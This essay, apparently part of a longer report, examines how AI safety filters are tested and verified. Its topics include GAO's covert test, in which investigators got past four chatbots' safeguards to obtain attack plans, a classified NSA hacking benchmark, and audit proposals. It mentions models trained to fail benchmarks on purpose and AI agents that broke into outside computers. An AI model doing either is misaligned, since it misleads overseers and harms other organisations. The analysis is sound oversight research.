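All four companies replied that their products had improved since the test. Anthropic and OpenAI also raised specific objections to GAO's method.

Anthropic pointed out that GAO had not compared the chatbots with ordinary internet searches, so the test could not measure uplift. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered any advantage in speed to be outside the scope of its work. Yet GAO claims in its summary that the chatbots turned existing information into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". The investigators measured the hours, but the weeks or months appear to be an estimate, because GAO had no second group working without a chatbot.

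GAO accepted several of Anthropic's other points, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the platforms. It tested each platform once, on one of two scenarios. Four successes out of four are still informative, because if investigators like these could get past a typical chatbot only half the time, they would have had about a 6% chance of succeeding all four times.

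OpenAI's main objection was that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of other sources. The objection is fair because the investigators assembled the plans themselves, drawing on outside sources and their own experience as well as ChatGPT. GAO pointed to the explanation of its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. This reply answers whether the safeguards failed, but it doesn't establish how much of the plans came from ChatGPT.

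OpenAI also examined 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its policies, according to FedScoop. If that count is right, ChatGPT followed the policies in 99% of those responses, and GAO still got what it wanted. Walsh, probably describing the same review, said one company had looked at more than 300 prompts and found that about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and a third were redirected to something less harmful.

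Someone planning an attack may need only a few harmful answers, and the acceptable ones may help him too, because much of a plan can consist of facts that are harmless on their own. A company that scores each response separately can therefore get an excellent result for a conversation that helped an attacker. The nuclear filter's 94.8% detection rate has a similar limitation, because it measures how many test prompts the filter caught, not how many people failed to get help.

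OpenAI then reran GAO's requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives. It also refused the requests behind the three failures. GAO did not verify these results. Even if they are accurate, they are fairly weak evidence that the newer model would withstand a new test, because a live investigator can change approach after a refusal, and rerunning old requests doesn't test for that.

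SpaceXAI, which owns Grok, argued that GAO had used paid US accounts, which the company considers lower risk than free or foreign ones and moderates differently. A foreign spy might therefore face stricter safeguards than GAO did. But the spy could probably get a paid US account, so a company that relaxes safeguards for those accounts has to be confident that it knows who is using them.

### What attack plans reveal about filters for secret information

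GAO's test is weak evidence about how well a filter like the nuclear one works, because the investigators asked about ordinary explosives and the electrical grid and may never have encountered a filter built by specialists for one kind of weapon. A chatbot's trained refusals cover many subjects, so a way around them might also work for nuclear questions, but a separate classifier would still check the conversation. Anthropic told GAO that it designs its safeguards assuming any one of them can fail.

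UK AISI had tested the safeguards on GPT-5 cooperatively before GAO got past those on the GPT-5 series. UK AISI had concentrated on biological misuse and GAO asked about different attacks, so GAO's success doesn't mean that UK AISI's work had failed. A company can have strong filters for biology and much weaker ones for explosives, and a good result for either is little evidence that its nuclear filter works.

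GAO's findings are more relevant to the danger that a chatbot will combine public facts into something harmful. GAO said none of the information was new. The harm came from combining it. The government made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979. A filter that checks each message separately is badly suited to this problem because every message may look harmless.

Experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops worried that a model could search scattered public records for a poorly protected nuclear site. The two grid plans are probably the closest comparison, since GAO's investigators got two chatbots to pick specific electrical substations to attack. Nuclear sites are far better guarded, and some of the responses overlooked physical barriers, so a plan to attack one might well be weaker. But chatbots will evidently help choose a target after someone gets past their safeguards.

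The test also showed that safeguards can take effect too late, after investigators already have the information. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK, and two others removed parts of the chat histories. GAO could not tell whether those removals were safety measures or errors.

Anthropic's nuclear filter may also act only after the user has the answer, but this delay matters less for nuclear weapons. A vehicle bomb might take days to prepare, so a warning after the conversation could easily come too late. A nuclear weapon takes far longer to build, which would give the company and the authorities more time to respond to a warning.

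### Inside access or surprise

| | Cooperative tests by CAISI and UK AISI | GAO's unannounced test |
|---|---|---|
| What testers could use | Unprotected models, internal documents, unreleased safeguards | Ordinary accounts |
| Company's consent | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| What they tested | Prototypes and deployed safeguards | The products that customers used |
| Finding the cause of a failure | Fairly easy | Often impossible |
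| Who published the account | Anthropic and OpenAI | GAO |

The cooperative tests are better for finding and fixing flaws. A tester who can see the scores and switch safeguards on and off can usually work out which one failed. GAO's investigators saw only the final answer, so they couldn't tell whether a classifier had missed the request or had never checked it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for more reasons when a test covers a whole system instead of just a model (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A tester with an ordinary account can test only the whole system.

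But testers can find some failures only by using an ordinary account. Testers who send prompts straight to the nuclear filter will measure how well it labels them, but may never notice that in real use it checks only some conversations, as it did when Anthropic announced it. Covert testers could notice such a gap if the filter blocked answers. If it only flagged conversations, they would see nothing unless the company contacted them or closed an account. They would have to identify themselves afterwards and ask how many of their conversations it had flagged.

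Companies may also behave differently when they know a test is under way. They can assign more staff to watch for misuse, or postpone an update that might cause trouble. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI did this, but GAO's method rules out the possibility. Anthropic's red teamers once set off the nuclear filter without knowing it was running, but they worked for the company, which reported the result itself.

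Cooperative testing also depends on the company's continued goodwill. NPR describes a lopsided relationship in which outside evaluators have to deal with the companies' power and possible conflicts of interest. In September 2026, six companies, including all four whose chatbots GAO had tested, signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledge might lead to more cooperative tests, but a company that can choose its evaluator and decide what the evaluator sees still has a lot of influence over the result.

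Covert testers are freer to report that safeguards failed, but they are less able to confirm that safeguards work. If GAO's investigators had given up after 12 hours with nothing, the safeguards might have been strong, or the investigators might have been unlucky or unskilled. A failed attack by experts who had months and full access would be much more reassuring, though still limited as evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that people can often learn little from test results beyond the specific settings of the test.

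Testers can also cooperate with a company after a covert test. In its letter to GAO, quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked for any further detail that would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO could share those details privately, then test again without warning some months later to check whether the fixes had reached the version that people use.

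## What changes when the test itself is classified?

GAO withheld its prompts but published its method, which let Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses in it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 directs national security officials to measure how good new AI models are at hacking. Outsiders can't look for weaknesses in that test because both the test and the score that triggers a review are classified.

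The order does not mention nuclear weapons, and the test measures what a model can do, not whether a filter works. The order still matters for filters because it makes trust depend on a secret test. Officials use the test to decide which models need a special review, and everyone else has to trust them that it measures the right thing.

### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains the testing rules. Trump gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for using it.

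A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. A hacking benchmark might test whether a model can find a flaw in a program and then exploit it. Officials use the process to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not define the term any further.

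Under the framework, a review would go roughly like this:

1. A company asks officials whether a model it is developing counts as covered.
2. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and security.
3. The company and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
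4. The company releases the model more widely.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision, but must first consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian government networks. The order isn't completely clear about what the Director decides. It refers to "such a determination" right after mentioning the threshold, so on a strict reading the Director only sets the threshold. Commentators generally assume that the Director also rules on individual models, and the order names no one else to do that.

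Section 3 does not name the Energy Department either, so the NNSA could take part only as one of the "other agencies" the named officials may coordinate with.

Trump's order also made the review voluntary, and nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, permit or advance approval for a new model. The White House said it was not "conducting oversight of all new models", according to PBS. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order was vague about how the NSA would choose models. The Congressional Research Service identified three ways a dangerous model could go undetected: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

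### Ability and safeguards

The NSA's benchmark evaluates capabilities, but the first big dispute after the order was about a safeguard. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed the protections on Anthropic's Fable 5 and got it to perform hacking tasks it should have refused. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that fast, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back after 19 days, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

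Anthropic argued that other released models could already do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Officials could have helped settle this by testing Fable 5 and competing models on the same benchmark. If the other models had done as well, the broken safeguard would have added little danger. But the government disclosed no specific threat, and if it had relied on a classified benchmark, it could hardly have published the comparison.

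The shutdown is also the main reason critics don't believe that the reviews are voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, calls the system licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. This is wrong about the order itself, since a company that refuses a review breaks no rule, but it is more convincing as a description of the companies' position. A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were a last resort after officials had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Companies that saw a competitor lose its main product overnight have a strong reason to agree to a review.

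### The framework that the public can't read

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time but would not reveal what was in it. An official said the government would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August, so the three may not have known how their comments had been handled. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the companies at the briefing had agreed to the arrangement. Most smaller companies and developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, were not invited.

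Outsiders know about the framework's contents largely through people who spoke to reporters. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), several sources described a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework apparently does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them, and officials from more than one agency would take part in the review.

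The phrase "national security risks" covers more than hacking, so officials might also use the framework to look at nuclear or biological dangers, although the benchmark in the order covers only hacking. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Such models are more likely to come with the filters that customers will get, so officials could test the filters as well as the models, but there is no public evidence that they do.

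The framework leaves out open models, even though filters on them are especially weak. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter.

### The attempts to get it released

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They ranged from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for less regulation. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts.

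The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued four agencies for it on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) explained the suit on the group's behalf. He argued that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

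The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. It did provide an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises:

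| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privilege |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The national security claim is puzzling. That exemption protects only properly classified information, but in August *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) described the framework as not classified, and the official's remark about broadcasting implied the same. Officials may have classified it later, or only some passages may be classified. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is close to the standard for Top Secret. It would be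 odd to go through such a document with staff from several companies unless they had clearances.

The index lists messages about trusted partners starting on 25 June, so officials were approving early access to at least one covered model five weeks before they finished the framework. When Protect Democracy asked about the legal authority for the framework, the government pointed to the draft order, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel and is also unavailable to the public.

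Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

### The case for secrecy

The best argument for a classified benchmark comes from one of the order's critics, Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group. Hickok acknowledges that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect (Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). If a published benchmark had 40 tasks about attacking email servers and none about the control systems of water plants, a foreign spy agency would learn where American officials were looking and where they weren't. Published tasks might also reveal software flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

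A published test also soon becomes less reliable. Its questions spread across the internet and into training data, so a later model may have seen the answers. A company might also prefer a low score, unlike on most benchmarks, because a model below the threshold avoids the review. It could train the model to fail the published tasks while keeping nearly all of its hacking ability, which is much harder to do when the tasks are secret.

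Semafor's *View* argues that the real purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with both cyber defence and attack, and that a government would want to keep this private anyway. This is also a reason for some unease, because the NSA hacks foreign networks and could itself make use of a model it judges to be alarmingly good at finding flaws. The order calls for rules on how officials may use the models they receive. Those rules are probably in the framework, so outsiders can't check whether the NSA may use a model for its own operations during the 30 days.

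The case for secrecy is weaker for hacking tests than for nuclear weapons tests in one respect. Knowledge of weapons physics stays dangerous for decades, but a software flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once people have installed the fix. The NSA could therefore publish its test tasks after a year or two and replace them with new ones, which the NNSA could not safely do with questions about bomb design.

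These arguments support hiding the benchmark, but the critics are mainly asking for the framework. The order treats the two separately and classifies only the benchmark. The framework is seven pages of rules about access, security and partners, and it probably doesn't contain any test tasks.

### What the critics object to

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside party with the necessary expertise is in a position to catch mistakes.

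Mistakes in a benchmark can easily change the result. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and a score of 75% triggers a review, but errors make 20 of the tasks impossible. A model that solves 80% of the 180 working tasks gets 144 right, which is 72% of the total, so it is not reviewed when it should be. Researchers would probably notice that no model ever solved those 20 tasks if the benchmark were public, but when it is classified, only the people who wrote it or work with them could notice.

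Hickok's main complaint is about accountability. The order does not require unclassified summaries for Congress and gives GAO no role. She also expected freedom of information requests for the criteria or results to fail, and the October letter suggests she was right. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and courts or independent experts can later examine the records.

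Her complaint is fair, but the order does not forbid oversight. Even if a president has not provided for it, Congress can demand a classified briefing or ask GAO to investigate. But someone in Congress has to know enough to ask. If officials had to report every year, they would have to explain a gap in their testing before anyone else had discovered it.

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists open questions about the framework's scope, including which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If the framework prevented a company from showing a covered model to UK AISI before release, filters would lose one of the few outside checks known to have worked.

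The coalition also objects on commercial grounds, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies while everyone else works without knowing the framework's details (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Small companies may be little affected for now, because most of them have nothing that officials would want to review. The disadvantage would grow if one of them built a model near the threshold and had to guess whether to delay the launch.

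### Which objections officials could meet without revealing the questions

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls as a precedent. Officials published limits such as the length of an encryption key but kept their assessment methods classified, so a company could work out its obligations without learning how the government did its tests. De Mooy suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers could use a public measure to find out whether they face a review, but the test itself would be secret.

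The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because hacking ability has no unit that anyone can count the way they can count the bits in an encryption key. The computing power used in training is easier to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Companies could therefore use a public limit only as a rough screen for when to ask for the secret test, and officials would have to revise it often.

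Other objections need even less:

| Objection | What could answer it | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't tell which models are covered | A rough public screen | The tasks and the exact threshold |
| Only large companies know the rules | The framework, with sensitive passages removed | Details of how the government protects the models |
| Nobody knows how officials choose trusted partners | Published criteria, which Liu wants NIST to write | The partners' names and the companies' customer lists |
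| Congress and the public get no reports | A classified report to Congress and a public summary | Individual scores |
| The NSA Director sets the standard and applies it | A second body with security clearances | Everything |

Releasing the framework would be the easiest of these steps. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials should hide anything that could help an attacker, but says there is no reason to hide a definition of "covered model". If the framework really has no clear definition, publishing it would be embarrassing, but that is not a national security reason to withhold it.

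A public summary would need to include the same details that CAISI could safely publish about its own tests, most importantly whether the safeguards were on and whether the company fixed the problems. Officials could leave out company names if including them seemed too risky.

Officials could also help developers who have no clearance. Hickok worries that these developers may not learn how their models did on classified tests. The NSA could write them a list of warning signs for hacking, as the NNSA did for nuclear weapons. A company could then use the list to improve its filters without seeing any test tasks.

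None of this would show whether the benchmark is any good. If the people who ran the test also wrote the summary, they would repeat their mistakes in it, and in the example above they would report in good faith that the model had scored 72%. Someone with a clearance who did not write the tasks would have to examine them, and Liu proposes giving this job to federally funded research centres.

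## How could someone who did not build a filter verify it?

Experts with security clearances who had no part in building a filter could verify it by writing their own prompts, running them through a complete copy of the system on a secure computer, and publishing only the totals. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has reported such a test of the nuclear filter. Companies and officials have promised or proposed several other outside checks, but most concern other dangers, and few would give the examiner access to weapons secrets.

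The problem extends beyond nuclear weapons. Brundage (2026), with co-authors from more than two dozen organisations, found that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading AI developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

A check's independence depends on who writes the criteria, holds the test material, runs the test and sees the result. Anthropic and the NNSA did all of this themselves in 2025. The table compares the alternatives. Several exist only as a promise or a short description, so some entries give the most likely interpretation.

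| Design | Who writes the criteria | Who holds the test material | Who runs the test | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research centre with clearances | Federal agencies | The centre and the agencies | The centre | The agencies |
| Outside evaluators embedded in a company | The evaluators and the company | The evaluators | The evaluators | The company, and others if the terms allow |
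| Federal examiners embedded in a company | Federal agencies | The examiners | The examiners | The government |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Mostly the company | The auditor | The auditor | The company and its board |
| Audit under Illinois law | The state | The auditor | The auditor | At least the company |
| Withheld test data at NIST | NIST | NIST | NIST | At least NIST and the developer |
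| Confidential evaluation | Whoever brings the test | Each side keeps its own | Software that both sides trust | Whoever the two sides agree on |

### Research centres that already have clearances

Iris Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would have federally funded research and development centres check the classified hacking benchmark. The government pays these centres to do long-term research for it, and a university or nonprofit usually manages them. Liu names four candidates: a MITRE centre for national security engineering, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

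Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for income and have no stake in how a model scores. Agencies would still make the final decision. Liu takes this division of labour from FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services.

Adding another assessor takes time and money, and the government has a model for at most 30 days before trusted partners get it. Liu replies that the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff. That seems a good answer on cost but is weaker on independence, because the centres work for the agencies whose benchmark they would check. A centre that found serious mistakes would be criticising its own customer.

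Her proposal covers tests of hacking ability, not filters, and none of the four centres specialises in designing nuclear weapons. But the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, are also federally funded research centres. Some of the Energy Department's laboratories helped to develop the nuclear filter, though Anthropic has not said which. A laboratory that did not take part could test it. Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's weapons work, partly because so few other people are allowed to see it. Both answer to the NNSA, so the check would come from a rival team rather than a separate institution, but that would still be much better than having the same people write the criteria and judge the results.

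Private evaluators would have more trouble. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November 2026 that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The government could solve the clearance problem, since it already clears thousands of contractors' employees, but the lack of capacity is harder to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading AI companies, so government assessment might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Private evaluators of nuclear filters may have only one customer.

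Gottheimer's bill might not cover the nuclear filter. It would require developers to give the NSA access to their most capable models before release. The reviews would look for abilities that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, but MeriTalk's list does not include nuclear weapons. A developer could also release a model if the government missed its deadline.

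### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 30 November Amodei outlined a law that would require other companies to do so. The evaluators would have "employee-like access", and the government could block models that independent testers judged unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

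Someone inside the company can learn things that test prompts will not reveal. She could ask what share of traffic the nuclear filter checks, when engineers last changed its cut-off, and what happens after it flags something. She might also read some conversations the filter passed as harmless, to see what it missed.

Employee-like access to the nuclear filter has limited value for an outside evaluator, because Anthropic's employees don't know the classified information either. An evaluator with a clearance could judge the answers, but she would have to report to the NNSA and let the agency decide what to pass on. She would also be reading users' private conversations on behalf of a weapons agency, which the original partners took steps to avoid.

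Outside auditors may also not be fully independent of the companies they check. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies so that the companies keep working with them. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom has suggested that state officials license auditors and possibly assign them to companies, so that no company could choose its own, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Licensed auditors would have to give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The legislature has not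 yet adopted these proposals.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would embed federal officials instead. First, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define a common scale of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Energy Department already sorts nuclear facilities by how dangerous they are. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish it within six months.

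A dedicated team of federal examiners would then work inside each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether each model's safeguards match its risk while the company is still building it. The proposal limits them to national security and keeps them out of content moderation and business decisions. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks in AI for military or intelligence missions could face civil liability and penalties.

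Of these plans, this one fits a nuclear filter best. It is about safeguards rather than abilities, the Energy Department's laboratories would help write the criteria, and the government could give its own examiners clearances. The published scale could be general and the details secret, as with the public list of what is usually Restricted Data.

But federal examiners who spend years in one company may come to see things its way, and the government would struggle to hire enough people who understand the newest models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the precedents for the proposal, partly addresses the first problem by limiting how long each of its resident inspectors can stay at one power plant. Hiring is a harder problem, as the Commerce Department's small testing centre has found.

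### Auditors under the accord and in Illinois

Besides pledging to work with an outside auditor, the six companies that signed the voluntary White House accord in September 2026 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, according to NPR. On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on these dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement:

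| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls that monitor whether models behave as intended |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance with the accord |

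The deadline for the auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards. Unless a company finishes its standards early, its auditor will start with little to audit against. The auditor will also be checking the company against the company's own standards.

The White House wants the controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", in response to AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. So a filter that stops a person from misusing Claude might fall outside the auditor's job. Guidance that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October might not cover such a filter either. It recommends independent auditors for the controls on AI agents during training and testing, according to The Vanguard USA.

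Companies can defend the accord by noting that it got six competitors to accept an outside auditor within about three months, while Congress had passed nothing. An auditor who has already worked with a company could later audit its nuclear filter. The auditor would need a security clearance for the secret part, and a company that hires an auditor in four weeks is unlikely to have found one who already has a clearance.

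Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, S.B. 315, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of advanced AI models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and cover compliance (Tam, *United States*).

A developer can pass a compliance audit even if its filter works badly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes assessors who confirm a developer's tests from those who use their own methods. An assessor confirming the 2025 test would check Anthropic's counts and the 94.8% figure calculated from them, but would not learn whether the filter catches prompts that the NNSA and Anthropic never thought of. Illinois also cannot give anyone access to Restricted Data, which only the federal government controls.

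State auditors could still verify some useful facts about a filter without seeing classified information. For example, the share of traffic that the filter checks is an ordinary business record, and an auditor doesn't need weapons expertise to understand it.

### Test data that nobody hands over

A test is more convincing if the developer has never seen the questions. In July 2026, NIST announced a platform for such tests, the AI Technology Evaluation. It will grade models in selected areas using "exclusive data" (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

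If NIST sends its questions to a model on the company's own servers, the data are no longer exclusive to NIST. The company has a record of the questions, and its next model may do better for that reason alone. NIST could avoid this by running models on its own machines or by replacing questions after each use. But a platform that grades models' performance doesn't necessarily test filters, and NIST is unlikely to hold secret questions about weapons because its role is unclassified.

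In March 2026, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, also began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping both sides' confidential data private, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

One method uses a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip designed so that even the machine's owner can't read its contents. The developer sends in its filter and the tester sends in the prompts, both encrypted. The chip proves to both sides that it is running the program they agreed on, then decrypts everything inside the enclave and runs the test. It outputs only the score, so neither side gets the other's material.

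Secure enclaves would suit the nuclear filter very well if weapons scientists could trust them. But researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from the chips, and a leak could reveal part of a weapon design. The rules on Restricted Data also require specially authorised computers, and encrypting the data sent to an enclave in a commercial data centre doesn't meet that requirement. The method could still be useful without handling the most sensitive secrets. It could protect prompts that are sensitive but unclassified, or it could run on a government computer, where it would mainly protect the company's model from the government.

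### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Arms control inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. A treaty may require a country to dismantle some of its warheads, and inspectors have to confirm that the objects it dismantles are real warheads. The country won't let them look inside because the design is secret.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. It is based on zero-knowledge proofs from cryptography, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

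A host has two cups with 40 marbles in each. She wants to prove to an inspector that the cups hold the same number without revealing the number. She prepares two buckets with 60 marbles in each, and hides that number from him too. The inspector decides at random which cup goes into which bucket, pours them in, and counts 100 marbles in each bucket. He now has some evidence that the cups were equal, but has learned nothing about how many marbles each held.

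If one cup had held only 30 marbles, the host could have put 70 in one of the buckets to hide the difference. But this works only if the inspector pours the short cup into that bucket, a 50% chance. If they repeat the exercise five times with fresh marbles, her chance of going undetected every time is one in 32, or about 3%.

In the warhead test, neutrons take the place of the marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and leaves a pattern on a bank of detectors. That pattern would reveal the design if anyone saw it, so the host preloads the detectors with its negative. When a genuine warhead adds the pattern, every detector ends up with the same total, apart from random variation, and the inspector sees a blank image. The inspector chooses which set of preloaded detectors goes with the object under test and which goes with a reference warhead that he already believes is genuine,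 perhaps one he picked at random from a deployed missile. The 2014 paper describes tests of the idea in computer simulations, and a team that included Glaser and Goldston later demonstrated it in a laboratory with metal cubes.

Some of this applies to a filter. Both sides commit before the test, neither can predict the random choice, and the test releases only a result that reveals nothing secret.

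A warhead inspector needs to know only whether an object matches the reference warhead, but there is no reference filter to compare Anthropic's with, and no agreed collection of all the dangerous conversations it should catch. The examiner of a nuclear filter also knows secrets that the company doesn't, whereas a warhead inspector doesn't know the design, which the inspected country does.

A company can change its filter the day after an inspection, whereas a warhead in a sealed container stays the same. A filter also has to work against people who choose their words to get past it, and a warhead can't be manipulated that way.

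### A test that gives away only totals

A workable test for the nuclear filter could go as follows:

1. Anthropic freezes the model, the filter and the cut-off. It records a digital fingerprint of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files.
2. It installs the complete system on a secure government computer.
3. Cleared experts from a laboratory that did not work on the filter write concerning and benign prompts. A second team labels them without seeing the first team's labels, and the experts drop any prompt on which the teams disagree.
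4. The experts lock the list. They then run every prompt once and record whether the system flags it.
5. The laboratory publishes the number of prompts of each kind, the number flagged, the date and the fingerprint.
6. An auditor compares the fingerprint with the version that customers are using and checks how much traffic that version covers.

The experts can write prompts from what they know rather than from the list of risk indicators. Unlike the 2025 test, this test could show that the list left out a route to a weapon. Restricted Data never leaves government computers, and no private conversation reaches the NNSA.

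Anthropic would have to hand over a copy of its most valuable product. It has already put Claude in a top secret environment for the NNSA, and the Commerce Department's agreements support classified tests of other companies' models, so this is not a new kind of risk. A company on bad terms with the government might also fear a rigged result, and could ask for a cleared observer from outside the Energy Department. GAO would be a sensible choice, since it already audits the NNSA and has cleared staff.

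If only totals are published, engineers can't see what the filter missed and so can't fix it. The NNSA could turn the misses into new risk indicators, as it did with its original findings. The experts would then need new prompts on those subjects, or the next test would measure how well Anthropic had followed the indicators.

Even the total number of flagged prompts can reveal something about the secret prompts used in the test. Suppose the filter flags 280 of 299 concerning prompts, and Anthropic then adds one rule about a particular metal. If the next version flags 289, at least nine of the secret prompts probably concerned that metal, and the engineers have learned something about what weapons scientists worry about. The laboratory could prevent most of this by limiting the number of tests and rounding the published figures.

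In a simpler version, the experts write unclassified prompts and send them from ordinary accounts. This tests the live system and needs no secure computer. But Anthropic records every prompt, so each one can be used for only one test, and the experts have to avoid the questions that matter most. A few dozen such prompts would be a useful supplement, to check that the live filter behaves like the copy.

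### How many prompts it would take

Suppose the experts want to show that the filter detects at least 99% of concerning prompts. If its true detection rate is d, and the prompts are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a miss is dⁿ. The experts want this chance to be no more than 5% for a filter that only just reaches 99%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 prompts with no misses. For 99.9% they need about 2,995. If the filter misses one or two, the claim can still stand, but only with a larger test:

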